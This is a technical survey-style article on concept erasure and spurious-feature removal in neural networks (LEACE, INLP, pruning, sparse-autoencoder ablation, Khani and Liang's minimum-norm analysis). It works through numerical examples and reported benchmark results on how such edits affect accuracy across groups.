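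When the concept and label directions are close, LEACE can remove much of the representation's covariance with the label, as can spectral attribute removal (SAL), which deletes the same subspace by orthogonal projection. SPLICE keeps all of this covariance by construction. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLICE outperforms earlier methods on Bias in Bios and on Winobias, which tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes when it links pronouns to occupations. Theorem 2 implies that SPLICE can outperform LEACE only when the head is frozen or regularized, or when nonlinear layers follow the edit.

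Language models are the most important case, because engineers seldom retrain the layers that follow the edit. *LEACE* tests this by deleting part-of-speech information from the input to every layer and measuring how well the model predicts text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the figure rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Predicting from token frequencies alone would give 2.90, which is better than the model did after SAL. Deleting random subspaces with the same number of dimensions left the figure at 0.69, so the number of deleted dimensions did not cause the increases.

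The difference between 1.73 and 3.24 suggests that the choice of projection strongly affects the loss when everything after it is frozen. The comparison doesn't isolate the projection, though, because SAL also lacks LEACE's bias term, so it moves activations towards zero instead of their mean, and because each edit changes the inputs used to compute the next layer's edit.

### When core features correlate with the concept

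Linear guardedness can require deleting core features even if the network represents them separately from the artifact. Suppose one activation, x₁, carries the core feature and equals the label y (1 or −1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A second activation, x₂, equals z, which is 1 with the artifact and −1 without it. For both y and z, the two values are equally common, and y and z agree in 90 per cent of samples. A head that uses only x₁ is correct 98 per cent of the time in every group.

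The head does not use the artifact, so there is nothing to correct. But x₁ has a covariance of 0.8 with z because the label does. The vector Σxz is therefore (0.8, 1), and deleting this vector leaves only the combination x₁ − 0.8x₂. The signal shrinks from 1 to 0.2 in samples where label and artifact agree, and accuracy falls to 66 per cent. It grows to 1.8 where they disagree, and accuracy rises to almost 100 per cent. Over the whole dataset, accuracy falls from 98 to 69 per cent. Neither SPLICE nor refitting the head helps, because no other combination is left.

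Deleting only x₂, the direction found by estimating within one class, would not have increased the loss. The activations would remain unguarded over the whole dataset because x₁ would still predict the artifact, but this is harmless if the aim is only to stop the head from using the artifact itself.

Several methods relax the global condition in this way. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* applies its constraint within each task label. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest refining INLP by training each probe on examples from one randomly chosen class. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) estimate the concept and task subspaces together in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, after finding that existing methods also removed part of the desirable features. Their approach no longer guarantees linear guardedness.

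### Probes that learn the task

Another problem with INLP is that its probes can pick up core features they do not need. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for a favourable case, where separate activations carry the task and the concept, and those for the concept are enough to predict it perfectly. They show that a probe that maximises the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest samples, also uses the task features if these help to separate those samples.

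For example, suppose the first coordinate carries the task and the second carries the concept. Samples with the concept are at (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and samples without it are at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The second coordinate separates the two sets perfectly, with a margin of 1. The probe instead weights both coordinates equally, because this increases the margin to 1.41.

Projecting out that direction replaces the first coordinate with half the difference between the task value and the concept value. A head that used only the task feature now depends on the concept as well. The remaining direction still predicts the concept for some samples, so a second round of INLP removes that direction too, leaving nothing.

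Kumar and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They first trained classifiers on data with only one value of the concept, so that the classifiers had no reason to use it. Then they applied INLP and kept the head frozen. An ideal removal method would have left these classifiers unchanged. The tests used four datasets:

- In MultiNLI, the task was to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words.
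- In Twitter-PAN16, the task was to detect whether a tweet mentions another user, and the concept was the author's gender.
- In Twitter-AAE, the task was to classify a tweet's sentiment, and the concept was the author's race.
- In a synthetic dataset, the task was to detect number words, and the concept was sentence length.

The experiments varied how often label and concept agreed, from 50 per cent (no correlation) upwards. On the synthetic data, accuracy eventually fell to random guessing (50 per cent) at every level of agreement, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. At every level except 50 per cent agreement, accuracy fell to random guessing on MultiNLI and below 60 per cent on the two Twitter datasets.

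Stopping INLP as soon as accuracy on the main task drops, as a safeguard, can leave a classifier that relies more on the concept than the original did. In the synthetic data with 80 per cent agreement, accuracy dropped at the seventh projection. By then, changing the sentence length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began.

These results also undermine the common inference behind amnesic probing, a method for interpreting language models that deletes a concept and treats a drop in accuracy as evidence that the model was using it. The classifiers in this experiment lost accuracy even though they had not used the concept. Kumar and colleagues expect the same failure in other methods based on probes. LEACE and SPLICE do not train a probe, but they can also damage a head that ignores the artifact, as the example with x₁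 and x₂ shows.

### What every method must lose

If the edited activations have to be fully independent of the concept, some loss is unavoidable. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) measures it in terms of entropy, the average amount of information needed to specify a variable. Let r be the edited activations, I the information that two variables share, and H(x|z) the entropy of x once z is known. If r contains no information about z, then

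I(r; x) ≤ H(x|z).

The paper assumes that the original activations fully determine the concept's value. The edit must then remove at least as much information as the concept contains, which is one bit for a concept with two equally common values. One bit may be a large part of the information the activations contain about the label, even though it is a small part of all the information they contain.

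By the same reasoning, r can share at most H(y|z) bits of information with the label y. If label and concept are both evenly split and agree in 90 per cent of samples, this limit is 0.47 bits out of the label's one bit. At 98 per cent agreement, it is 0.14 bits.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, measure the lost accuracy in classification errors. They study demographic parity, which requires a classifier to give positive predictions at the same rate to people with and without some attribute, such as a particular gender. If the true rates of positives differ between the two groups, a single predicted rate cannot match both. The groups' error rates must then add up to at least the difference between the true rates, so at least one group's error rate is half that difference or more.

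With 90 per cent agreement, the true rates are 90 and 10 per cent. The error rates in the two populations then add up to at least 80 percentage points, so accuracy is at most 60 per cent when the populations are equally large. This is below the 69 per cent in the example with x₁ and x₂. Linear guardedness requires equal average scores but not equal rates of positive decisions, so it is a weaker requirement and allows higher accuracy.

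Neither limit applies if the label and concept are independent in the data. Both describe the accuracy lost by requiring independence from the concept, which is a stricter goal than not using it. In the skin images that Rieger and colleagues used, no patient with a patch had a malignant lesion, compared with roughly 19 per cent of those without one. A classifier that made no mistakes on these images would therefore violate demographic parity. If parity were enforced, the error rates for the two groups would add up to at least about 19 percentage points, even if the classifier judged every lesion by its appearance alone.

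## Deleting a unit that serves several features

Since pruning a unit is a projection along a coordinate axis, the earlier formula for the change in score becomes simpler. With a frozen linear head, pruning unit i changes the score by

−wᵢ(aᵢ − zᵢ),

where wᵢ is the head's weight on the unit, aᵢ is its activation and zᵢ is the value that replaces it. The analyst can choose only among the axes that exist, and the artifact direction may not lie close to any of them. If a watermark shifts 25 units equally, its direction has a cosine of 0.2 with each of their axes, and pruning one unit removes only 4 per cent of the squared length of the shift. A projection along the watermark's own direction would delete one dimension. Pruning has to delete 25, along with everything else those units respond to.

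Most units probably respond to more than one feature. The superposition hypothesis, which *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) summarises, attributes this to networks representing more features than they have units.

### A unit that responds to a watermark and a texture

Suppose a unit responds with 1.0 to a watermark and with 0.4 to a texture that is a core feature of the positive class. The head gives the unit a weight of 2, so the watermark adds 2.0 to the score and the texture adds 0.8. Another unit responds only to the texture and adds 1.0. The bias is −0.9, and the model predicts the positive class when the score is above zero.

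Half of the clean images have the texture, so the shared unit's mean activation on clean images is 0.2. In a mixed reference set where half the images have the texture and a quarter have the watermark, the mean is 0.45. The table lists the scores after replacing the shared unit's activation with zero or with either mean.

| Image | Before | Zero | Clean mean (0.2) | Mixed mean (0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
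| Texture, no watermark | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| No texture, no watermark | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| No texture, watermark | 1.1 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

All three edits remove the watermark's influence completely and narrow the score gap between clean images with and without the texture from 1.8 to 1.0. The replacement value only determines where the scores fall relative to the threshold. Zero leaves the textured images a margin of just 0.1, while the clean mean splits the reduction in the gap equally between the classes. The mixed mean scores every image as if it had a quarter of a watermark, which puts the images without texture on the boundary. Moving the threshold or refitting the bias would make the three edits equivalent.

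If the deleted unit's value is replaced with zero or the clean mean, clean images with and without the texture are still classified correctly, so a test with little noise would show no loss of accuracy. They are still classified correctly because the other unit holds a redundant copy of the texture. Without that copy, the two kinds of image would get identical scores after the edit, whatever the replacement value.

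### Pruning several units

The copy helps only while it remains in the network. Suppose it also responds weakly to the watermark and the analyst deletes it too. The first deletion did not reduce accuracy, but the second removes the remaining gap of 1.0 and leaves nothing to separate the classes. Testing units one at a time can therefore make each seem dispensable when the network needs at least one of them. In a deep network, each deletion also changes the inputs to later layers, which can reduce accuracy further.

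A language model's performance on a task can depend on a small share of its neurons. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), pruning the 10 per cent of neurons most relevant to the target task reduced performance on that task to nearly zero, while performance on other tasks remained relatively stable. But an influential neuron may carry either a core or a spurious feature. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore prunes the most influential 5 to 40 per cent of neurons in one layer after another and checks each result on validation data. Pruning these neurons improves generalisation in some layers and degrades performance in others.

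The measured loss of accuracy also depends on whether the model is tested on its training images or on new ones. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) altered a few critical neurons in networks trained on Waterbirds, a set of bird images where the background usually matches the kind of bird. For the minority groups, where the background doesn't match, training accuracy fell but test accuracy stayed relatively stable, so measuring the damage on training images would have overstated it.

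### Suppressing what the approved data do not use

Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, prune networks without knowing what the artifact is. The user has a small set of clean examples and approves the network's predictions and explanations for them. The method then multiplies each unit's activation by

cᵢ = E[aᵢ²] / (E[aᵢ²] + λ),

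where E is the average over the approved examples and λ sets the strength of the pruning. A unit that is inactive on all of them gets a factor of zero, which is zero ablation, and a very active unit keeps a factor close to one.

The formula handles shared units poorly. In the watermark example, the shared unit's mean squared activation on clean images is 0.08, so setting λ = 0.08 gives it a factor of 0.5. The unit then keeps half of the watermark's influence and loses half of its texture signal. A second version of the method therefore prunes principal components instead of units. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the approved activations vary along them.

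Linhardt and colleagues compared pruning units with pruning principal components on handwritten digits with different artifacts. Pruning units worked well when the artifact was a few pixels in a corner, which changed the activations of relatively few units. It lowered accuracy when the artifact was a blur, a colour shift or a missing lower part of the digit. Pruning principal components kept accuracy high in every case. This suggests that better axes reduce the damage, although the methods also differ in another way: pruning units shrinks activations towards zero, while pruning components shrinks them towards their mean.

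In most of their experiments, the authors chose the strongest pruning that lowered validation accuracy by no more than 5 per cent. They then tested the networks on clean examples and on the same examples with the artifact added to all of them. The results for pruning principal components varied:

- For film reviews, the artifact was a stock sentence added to a quarter of the positive training reviews. Pruning lowered clean accuracy from 92.4 to 90.1 per cent, but raised accuracy with the sentence on every review from 50 to 88.8 per cent.
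- For digits with the corner artifact, pruning almost closed a gap of about 30 per cent between clean and altered images, and cost about 4 per cent in clean accuracy.
- For ISIC images with coloured patches, pruning preserved clean accuracy and raised accuracy on patched images by more than 10 percentage points, but the network still relied on the patches to some extent.
- For photographs of mountain bikes with a grey frame, pruning did not improve accuracy on framed images, perhaps because the frame had little effect to begin with.

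These accuracy losses partly reflect how large a drop in validation accuracy the authors chose to tolerate. On the digits, allowing no drop would have removed the dependence on the artifact without reducing accuracy. A user who has never seen the artifact cannot know this, because they can't tell from clean validation images how much of the dependence remains.

Accuracy also falls for a different reason when the approved data omit a valid strategy. With as few as 25 examples per class, clean accuracy tended to fall because the examples did not cover every feature the network needed. More examples usually helped, though not on the digits or in one of the ImageNet tasks.

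Such a loss may barely affect overall accuracy if it falls on a small group. In a test on CelebA, the authors approved 200 blond and 200 non-blond images that the network had classified correctly, mainly from the hair itself. After pruning, recall of blond people rose among men and people wearing neckties, where it had been low. Recall over the whole dataset barely changed, but it fell substantially for people wearing hats and for blurry photographs.

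The hair is hard to see in these images, and the authors think the original network had relied on weakly correlated features such as lipstick or heavy makeup. Classifying the approved images did not require these features, so pruning could remove them. Makeup is a spurious feature for hair colour, not a core one, but the pruned network had little else to use in these images.

### Ablating sparse features instead of neurons

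A sparse autoencoder offers finer units to delete. It is a separate network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at a time:

x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, b is a constant and ε(x) is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Ablating feature i subtracts fᵢ(x)vᵢ. This changes nothing when the feature is inactive, so zero is a more natural replacement value for a feature than for a neuron. However, ablating a feature that responds to both a watermark and a texture would still cause damage, and any part of the artifact in ε(x) would remain.

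Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, using biographies from Bias in Bios. They trained a linear head on activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. In a procedure they call SHIFT, they identified the 67 features that mattered most to the classifier, inspected them and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

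For comparison, they replaced the activations of 55 neurons with their means. They could not choose these neurons by inspection because the neurons were too hard to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 100, raters gave the most influential neurons in this task an average of 36.0 for interpretability, against 81.5 for the most influential sparse features. The researchers instead used the balanced data to select neurons, an advantage that SHIFT did not have. A later version of the paper reports the same experiment on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, with 43 features or 43 neurons ablated.

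The table shows how often predictions matched the person's profession and how often they matched the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female. A 50 per cent match with gender means the predictions did not depend on gender overall. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, which is possible because the four groups are the same size. "Typical" covers male professors and female nurses, and "atypical" covers female professors and male nurses.

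| Model and edit | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy, typical | Accuracy, atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, unedited | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| Pythia, neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
| Pythia, sparse features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Pythia, sparse features ablated, head refitted | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Pythia, head trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% |
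| Gemma, unedited | 67.7% | 81.9% | 99.6% | 35.8% |
| Gemma, neurons ablated | 65.1% | 84.3% | 99.4% | 30.8% |
| Gemma, sparse features ablated | 76.0% | 51.5% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| Gemma, sparse features ablated, head refitted | 95.0% | 52.4% | 97.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma, head trained on balanced data | 95.0% | 50.6% | 95.6% | 94.4% |

Ablating neurons barely affected the typical groups, but only because the classifier still relied on gender. In Gemma, ablation even increased that reliance. According to the authors, this happened because the neurons most involved in predicting gender also helped to predict profession.

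Ablating sparse features removed most of the dependence on gender in both models, but Gemma's accuracy stayed 19 points below that of the head trained on balanced data. Its worst group scored 50.0 per cent. This must be an atypical group, because the two typical groups average 77.5 per cent, and if one of them had scored 50.0 the other would have to exceed 100. The other atypical group therefore scored 99.0 per cent. The simplest explanation is that the ablation shifted the scores towards one profession, as zeroing the shared unit did in the watermark example.

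Refitting the head on the same male professors and female nurses recovered the full 19 points, so the ablation had not deleted the information about profession. The authors did not refit the head after ablating neurons, so the comparison between neurons and sparse features holds only for frozen heads. Deleting equal numbers of neurons and sparse features is also not an equally strong intervention. In a separate grammar task, eliminating Pythia's performance took only a few sparse features but hundreds of neurons.

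The biographies are also an easy test. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, points out that gender appears mostly in particular words. Ablating only the 10 features directly after Pythia's input embedding gave 85.6 per cent accuracy overall and 72.3 per cent in the worst group. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84 and 58.5 per cent. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the text before training a new head, without any autoencoder, gave 93.7 and 89.2 per cent. Because this artifact is so easy to separate from the core features, the results are little evidence of how ablation would work on one that overlaps with them.

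### Do finer units reduce the damage?

On the available evidence, sparse features allow more complete removal than neurons, but they do not reliably protect accuracy when the head is frozen. A common benchmark can hide this difference. As *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes it, the benchmark ablates the features most associated with the spurious signal, trains a new classifier on the result and calculates

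(A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base).

The three accuracies are those of the new classifier, the original one and one trained on balanced data. By this formula, Gemma would score 1.0 after refitting but 0.3 with its frozen head. A low score can mean either that the spurious signal survived or that core features were removed along with it. The score also depends on the autoencoder. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that its training method consistently achieved higher scores than the standard one on Pythia-160M.

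Studies that measure removal and retained performance separately are more informative. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) reduced demographic bias in Gemma-2-9B by ablating sparse features, without making the model worse at recognising demographic groups. Selecting features by their effect on the output worked for race and gender stereotypes about professions, while selecting them by correlation worked better for bias about education.

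*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that ablating individual spurious features in image classifiers made them rely less on those features, with minimal loss of overall accuracy on ImageNet. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so even losing all accuracy on one class would lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) instead limits the accuracy loss in each group. In one setting, it allows a drop of up to 4 per cent in other groups to improve the worst one.

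Even edits to single weights, which are smaller parts of a network than units, can be too strong. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) reduced the gap between average and worst group accuracy to 0.1 per cent on MetaShift, an image dataset with spurious correlations. Stronger edits lowered worst group accuracy again, because a different group, which still relied on the removed feature, then had the lowest accuracy.

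## Why accuracy can fall even when the core features are left intact

The losses described so far came from edits that altered or deleted core features, or from a head that no longer suited its inputs. Khani and Liang (FAccT 2021) study a case with neither problem. The core features determine the target exactly and are left untouched, yet a model trained without the spurious feature can have a higher test error than one trained with it.

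### Choosing among perfect fits

The setting is linear regression without noise. Each example has d core features, collected in a vector z (earlier sections used this letter for a reference point and for a concept's label). Two fixed vectors, θ* and β*, determine the target y and the spurious feature s:

y = θ*ᵀz and s = β*ᵀz.

The spurious feature s contains no information about the target y that the core features z lack. There are fewer training examples than core features, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm fit. In linear regression, gradient descent reaches this solution when it starts from zero.

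Let Π be the projection onto the span of the training examples. Directions in this span are seen, and directions perpendicular to it are unseen. The core model, which uses only z, has weights Πθ*. These equal the true weights θ* in the seen directions and are zero in the unseen ones, since any weight there would increase the norm without improving the fit.

The full model also gets s, with a weight w. Once w is fixed, the weights on z only have to produce the remainder y − ws, and the smallest ones that do so are Π(θ* − wβ*). The total to minimise is therefore

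‖Πθ* − wΠβ*‖² + w² = θ*ᵀΠθ* − 2w·θ*ᵀΠβ* + w²(1 + β*ᵀΠβ*).

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = θ*ᵀΠβ* / (1 + β*ᵀΠβ*).

The numerator measures how closely the target and s agree in the seen directions. Whenever it is nonzero, the full model uses s, even though z alone could fit perfectly. It does so because spreading an effect over more weights reduces the sum of their squares. For example, replacing one weight of 2 with two weights of 1 reduces the sum from 4 to 2.

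Since s is itself a combination of core features, one can rewrite the full model in terms of z alone. Its weights are then

Πθ* + w(I − Π)β*.

The two models make the same predictions in every direction seen in training. In the unseen directions, the core model treats the target as constant, while the full model treats it as varying like w times s. The training data doesn't support either treatment, so which is better depends on the test data.

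### When removal raises the error

Proposition 1 in the paper makes this precise. Let Σ = E[zzᵀ] describe the core features in the test data, or in one group of it, and define

A = θ*ᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)β* and B = β*ᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)β*.

A measures how the unseen parts of the target and of s vary together in the test data, and B measures the size of the unseen part of s. Expanding the squared errors gives

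full model's error − core model's error = w²B − 2wA.

Removing s raises the error exactly when this difference is negative. That requires w and A to have the same sign and |w| to be less than 2|A|/B.

The first condition requires the relationship between the target and s to have the same sign in the unseen directions as in the seen ones. The second limits how far the full model can overshoot A/B, the best weight for s in the unseen directions. The weight w improves on zero as long as it is closer to A/B than zero is.

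### Retraining compared with deleting a weight

The paper's smallest example has two core features, with θ* = [2, 2] and β* = [1, α]. The only training example is z = [1, 0], so s = 1 and y = 2. The core model learns the weights [2, 0]. The formula gives the full model a weight of w = 1 on s and weights of [1, 0] on the core features. Since s is itself a combination of the core features, the full model's weights in terms of z alone are [2, α]. Its second weight therefore comes entirely from β*, and is less accurate the further α is from the true value of 2.

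Khani and Liang compare only the full model and the retrained one. Editing with a frozen head corresponds to a third model, obtained by deleting the full model's weight on s, which leaves [1, 0]. If the test features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1, the expected squared errors are (α − 2)² for the full model, 4 for the retrained one and 5 for the edited one.

| α | Full model | Retrained without s | Weight on s deleted |
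|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| −0.1 | 4.41 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The edited model's additional error comes from the first feature, the only one the training data covered. The full model had assigned half of that feature's effect to s, so once s is deleted, the edited model predicts 1 on its own training example, where the right answer is 2. Retraining restores the missing half. At α = −0.1, retraining lowers the error slightly, while editing raises it.

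The theorem therefore applies to retraining, not editing. For uncorrelated features with variance 1, editing adds w²·β*ᵀΠβ* to the retrained model's error, so the edited model is never more accurate. When features are correlated, the edited model's errors on them can cancel enough to make it more accurate than the retrained one, as happens in the example when the covariance between the two features is below −0.25.

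How much removing s increases the error also depends on the units of s, which are arbitrary. If α is 2 and the values of s are multiplied by ten, a smaller weight on s has the same effect, so the minimum-norm fit relies on s more. The effective weight on the original s rises from 1 to 1.98, and the full model's error rises from 0 to 3.84, almost as high as the retrained model's error of 4.

### Unequal effects on groups

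With two unseen features, removal can help one group and harm another. Let θ* = [2, 2, 2] and β* = [1, 2, −2], with z = [1, 0, 0] as the only training example. Again, w = 1. The core model's weights are [2, 0, 0], and the full model's weights in terms of z are [2, 2, −2]. The full model has the correct weight on the second feature but the wrong sign on the third.

Write Σ22 and Σ33 for the mean squares of the second and third features in a group, and Σ23 for the mean of their product. The errors are

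core model: 4(Σ22 + 2Σ23 + Σ33), full model: 16Σ33.

Removing s lowers the error exactly when Σ22 + 2Σ23 < 3Σ33. It therefore helps groups that vary mostly in the third feature and harms groups that vary mostly in the second. The preprint misprints the condition as 2Σ23 + 3Σ22 ≤ Σ33 and reverses the two groups, and a summary on the Stanford AI Lab blog repeats the reversal. The condition derived here agrees with the preprint's own remark that the full model recovers the second weight exactly but does worse than the core model on the third.

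Suppose the features are uncorrelated, and the first group has a variance of 4 in the second feature and 1 in the third, while the second group has the reverse. Removing s raises the first group's error from 16 to 20 and lowers the second group's from 64 to 20. If the groups are equally large, the overall error falls from 40 to 20, and you can't tell from the overall error that predictions got worse for half of the cases.

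### Disjoint features and balanced data

Removing s can raise the error even when s and the target depend on different core features, so that no feature has a nonzero weight in both θ* and β*. This follows from Khani and Liang's first corollary, which applies to any θ* and β* that are not multiples of each other. With at least four core features and few enough examples, one can choose a training set and two test sets such that removing s lowers the error on one test set and raises it on the other.

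A small example, constructed from the formulas rather than taken from the paper, shows how this can happen. Let θ* = [1, 0, 1, 0] and β* = [0, 1, 0, 1], with a single training example [1, 1, 0, 0]. The first two features occur together, so the example does not show which of them matters, and s appears relevant. The full model gives s a weight of 1/3. Its weights in terms of z are [1/3, 2/3, 0, 1/3], while the core model's are [1/2, 1/2, 0, 0].

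When the third and fourth features also occur together at test time, as in the input [0, 0, 1, 1], the target is 1. The full model predicts 1/3 and the core model predicts 0, so removal raises the squared error from 0.44 to 1. When the two features have opposite signs, as in [0, 0, 1, −1], the target is still 1 but the full model predicts −1/3, so removal lowers the squared error from 1.78 to 1.

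Removal never raises the error if the features are disjoint and, at test time, uncorrelated with equal variances. Disjointness makes θ*ᵀβ* zero, so any agreement between the target and s in the seen directions is matched by equal disagreement in the unseen ones, and the full model's guess has the wrong sign. In the four-feature example, removal then lowers the error from 2 to 1.5. However, real core features are rarely uncorrelated.

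Balancing the data offers no guarantee either. Developers sometimes add examples until each value of the spurious feature occurs equally often with each label. If Z contains the training examples as rows, and S and Y list their values of s and y, the weight on s becomes

w = Sᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Y / (1 + Sᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹S).

Even when balance makes SᵀY zero, w can be nonzero because the matrix (ZZᵀ)⁻¹ gives some examples more influence than others. Take four examples that cover every combination of s = ±1 and y = ±1 once and have no core features in common. If the two examples with s = y have length 1 and the other two have length 2, w is 0.43. The shorter examples need larger core weights, so using s to fit them reduces the core weights more. The paper's second corollary shows more generally that, for any lists of s and y that are not proportional, there are core features for which removal helps and others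 for which it hurts.

The same corollary covers test sets in which s and y take the same values as in training. In one of the paper's examples, the correlation between s and y doesn't change, yet the full model's squared errors on two test inputs add up to 1.89, compared with 1 for the core model. Predicting the effect of removing s therefore requires knowing how the core features vary in the training and test data, as well as how s relates to the label.

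### Experiments on small networks

Khani and Liang tested whether nonlinear and real-data models behave similarly. They used three tasks:

- In CelebA, a two-layer network with 128 hidden units predicts whether a celebrity wears lipstick. The spurious feature is a variable for wearing earrings, which they appended to the pixels.
- In Double-MNIST, a similar network sees two handwritten digits side by side and has to name the left one. The digits match in 90 per cent of cases, and the label of the right one is the spurious feature.
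- For toxic comments, a logistic regression works from word frequencies. The spurious features are 17 identity terms, such as "gay" or "black", which a neutral token replaces in the core model's input.

The first two models had 1,000 labelled examples and the third had 500. The table gives average accuracies over 50 runs. The last column refers to robust self-training, a remedy described below.

| Test data | Share of test data | Full model | Retrained without s | Robust self-training |
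|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, all | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Double-MNIST, all | 100% | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Matching digits | 90% | 96.6% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Different digits | 10% | 53.4% | 64.1% | 56.7% |
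| Toxic comments, all | 100% | 90.1% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

Overall accuracy fell by about a point or less in each task, but the changes within groups were much larger. Accuracy rose by almost 26 points for people who wore only earrings and fell by 11 for people who wore both. In the toxic-comment task, the largest gap in accuracy between identity terms fell from 70.1 to 28.4 points for toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 for non-toxic ones. Accuracy changed most for comments containing "gay", falling by 40 points on the toxic ones and rising by 19 on the others.

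Removal lowers overall accuracy on CelebA by one point, but the two groups that lost accuracy make up two thirds of the images. If the four groups are weighted equally, accuracy rises from 73.3 to 77.6 per cent. Worst-group accuracy also rises, from 33.3 to 59.1 per cent. Double-MNIST shows the same pattern. If the right digit were independent of the left one, only a tenth of the pairs would match, and the group figures imply that removal would then raise accuracy from about 58 to 67 per cent. Some of the reported loss is therefore accuracy that the model had gained from the shortcut, and the experiments don't show how much comes from a change in which fit the learner prefers.

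Accuracy on the toxic comments falls for yet another reason. Khani and Liang found comments that are toxic about some identities but not others, so replacing the identity term removes information that the label depends on. They also found biased labels, such as a toxic label on a comment that only called a user gay. A model given the term can reproduce these labels, and its predictions are then counted as correct.

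The experimenters also removed only part of what a model could use. The CelebA core model no longer receives the earrings variable, but the earrings are still visible in the photograph. In Double-MNIST, the core model's input still includes the right-hand digit, which may be why the model remains 31 points less accurate when the two digits differ than when they match. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, the experimenters also tuned a multiplier for the earrings variable. As the one-example case showed, such a multiplier can change how much a model relies on a feature.

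Under this theory, the effect should shrink as the training set grows, because more examples leave fewer unseen directions. Once the examples span every direction, both linear models recover θ* exactly. On Double-MNIST, the gap between the full and core models shrank with more training data. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a network that recognises the left digit better also gains less from a shortcut. Results from small networks with 1,000 labels also don't establish how large the effect would be in a large pretrained network with a refitted head.

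### Robust self-training

If the full model's estimate for the unseen directions happens to be good, robust self-training can preserve it without keeping s as an input. This method trains the full model on the labelled data, uses it to label a large set of unlabelled examples, and then trains a model without s on both sets. Earlier researchers developed it to protect models against small manipulations of their inputs.

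In the two-feature example, the full model would give an unlabelled input [0, 1] the label α. A core model that fits this label as well as the original example gets the weights [2, α], which are the full model's weights in terms of z. Khani and Liang prove that in their linear setting, with more than d independent unlabelled examples, a core model trained this way makes the same predictions as the full model on every input where s = β*ᵀz.

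The models differ when the spurious feature s changes while the core features z stay the same. Neither the core model nor the self-trained model can respond to such a change. When an example counts as correct only if every possible value of s leads to the right answer, the full model's accuracy was 66.7 per cent on CelebA, 47.3 on Double-MNIST and 74.9 on the toxic comments. Khani and Liang also prove that, over a suitable range of values for s, the full model's worst-case error is never lower than the core model's, because for any input some value of s makes the full model give the core model's prediction.

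Self-training copies the full model's bad predictions along with its good ones. With α = −1, it would raise the error from 4, the result of plain retraining, back to 9. In the experiments, this drawback was smaller than the theory predicts. The self-trained model recovered 0.7 of the lost point on CelebA and kept nearly all of the gain for people who wore only earrings. On Double-MNIST, it recovered the whole loss but kept only about a third of the gain on different digits. For toxic comments, unlabelled data helped less, as expected when the removed words affect the correct label.

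The method suits a spurious feature that is a separate input. A band-aid is part of the photograph, so a self-trained model could learn to recognise it and reproduce the full model's response to it. Preventing this would require covering the band-aids in the second training set. The network would then learn the full model's shortcut only to the extent that other parts of the image predict it.

### Regularization when there is enough data

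Khani and Liang's result depends on having too few examples. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study linear models that can have more examples than features. In their setup, the target depends only on the core features and noise, and the spurious features are correlated with the core ones. They measure a model's reliance on the spurious features by replacing an input's core features with unrelated ones and calculating the covariance between the model's output and the original target.

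The model's reliance on the spurious feature averages to zero over the noise if there is no regularization and there are enough examples for a unique solution. A ridge penalty makes this reliance nonzero again, for a reason similar to the one for minimum-norm fits. Moving part of the core feature's effect to a correlated spurious feature can reduce the sum of the squared weights.

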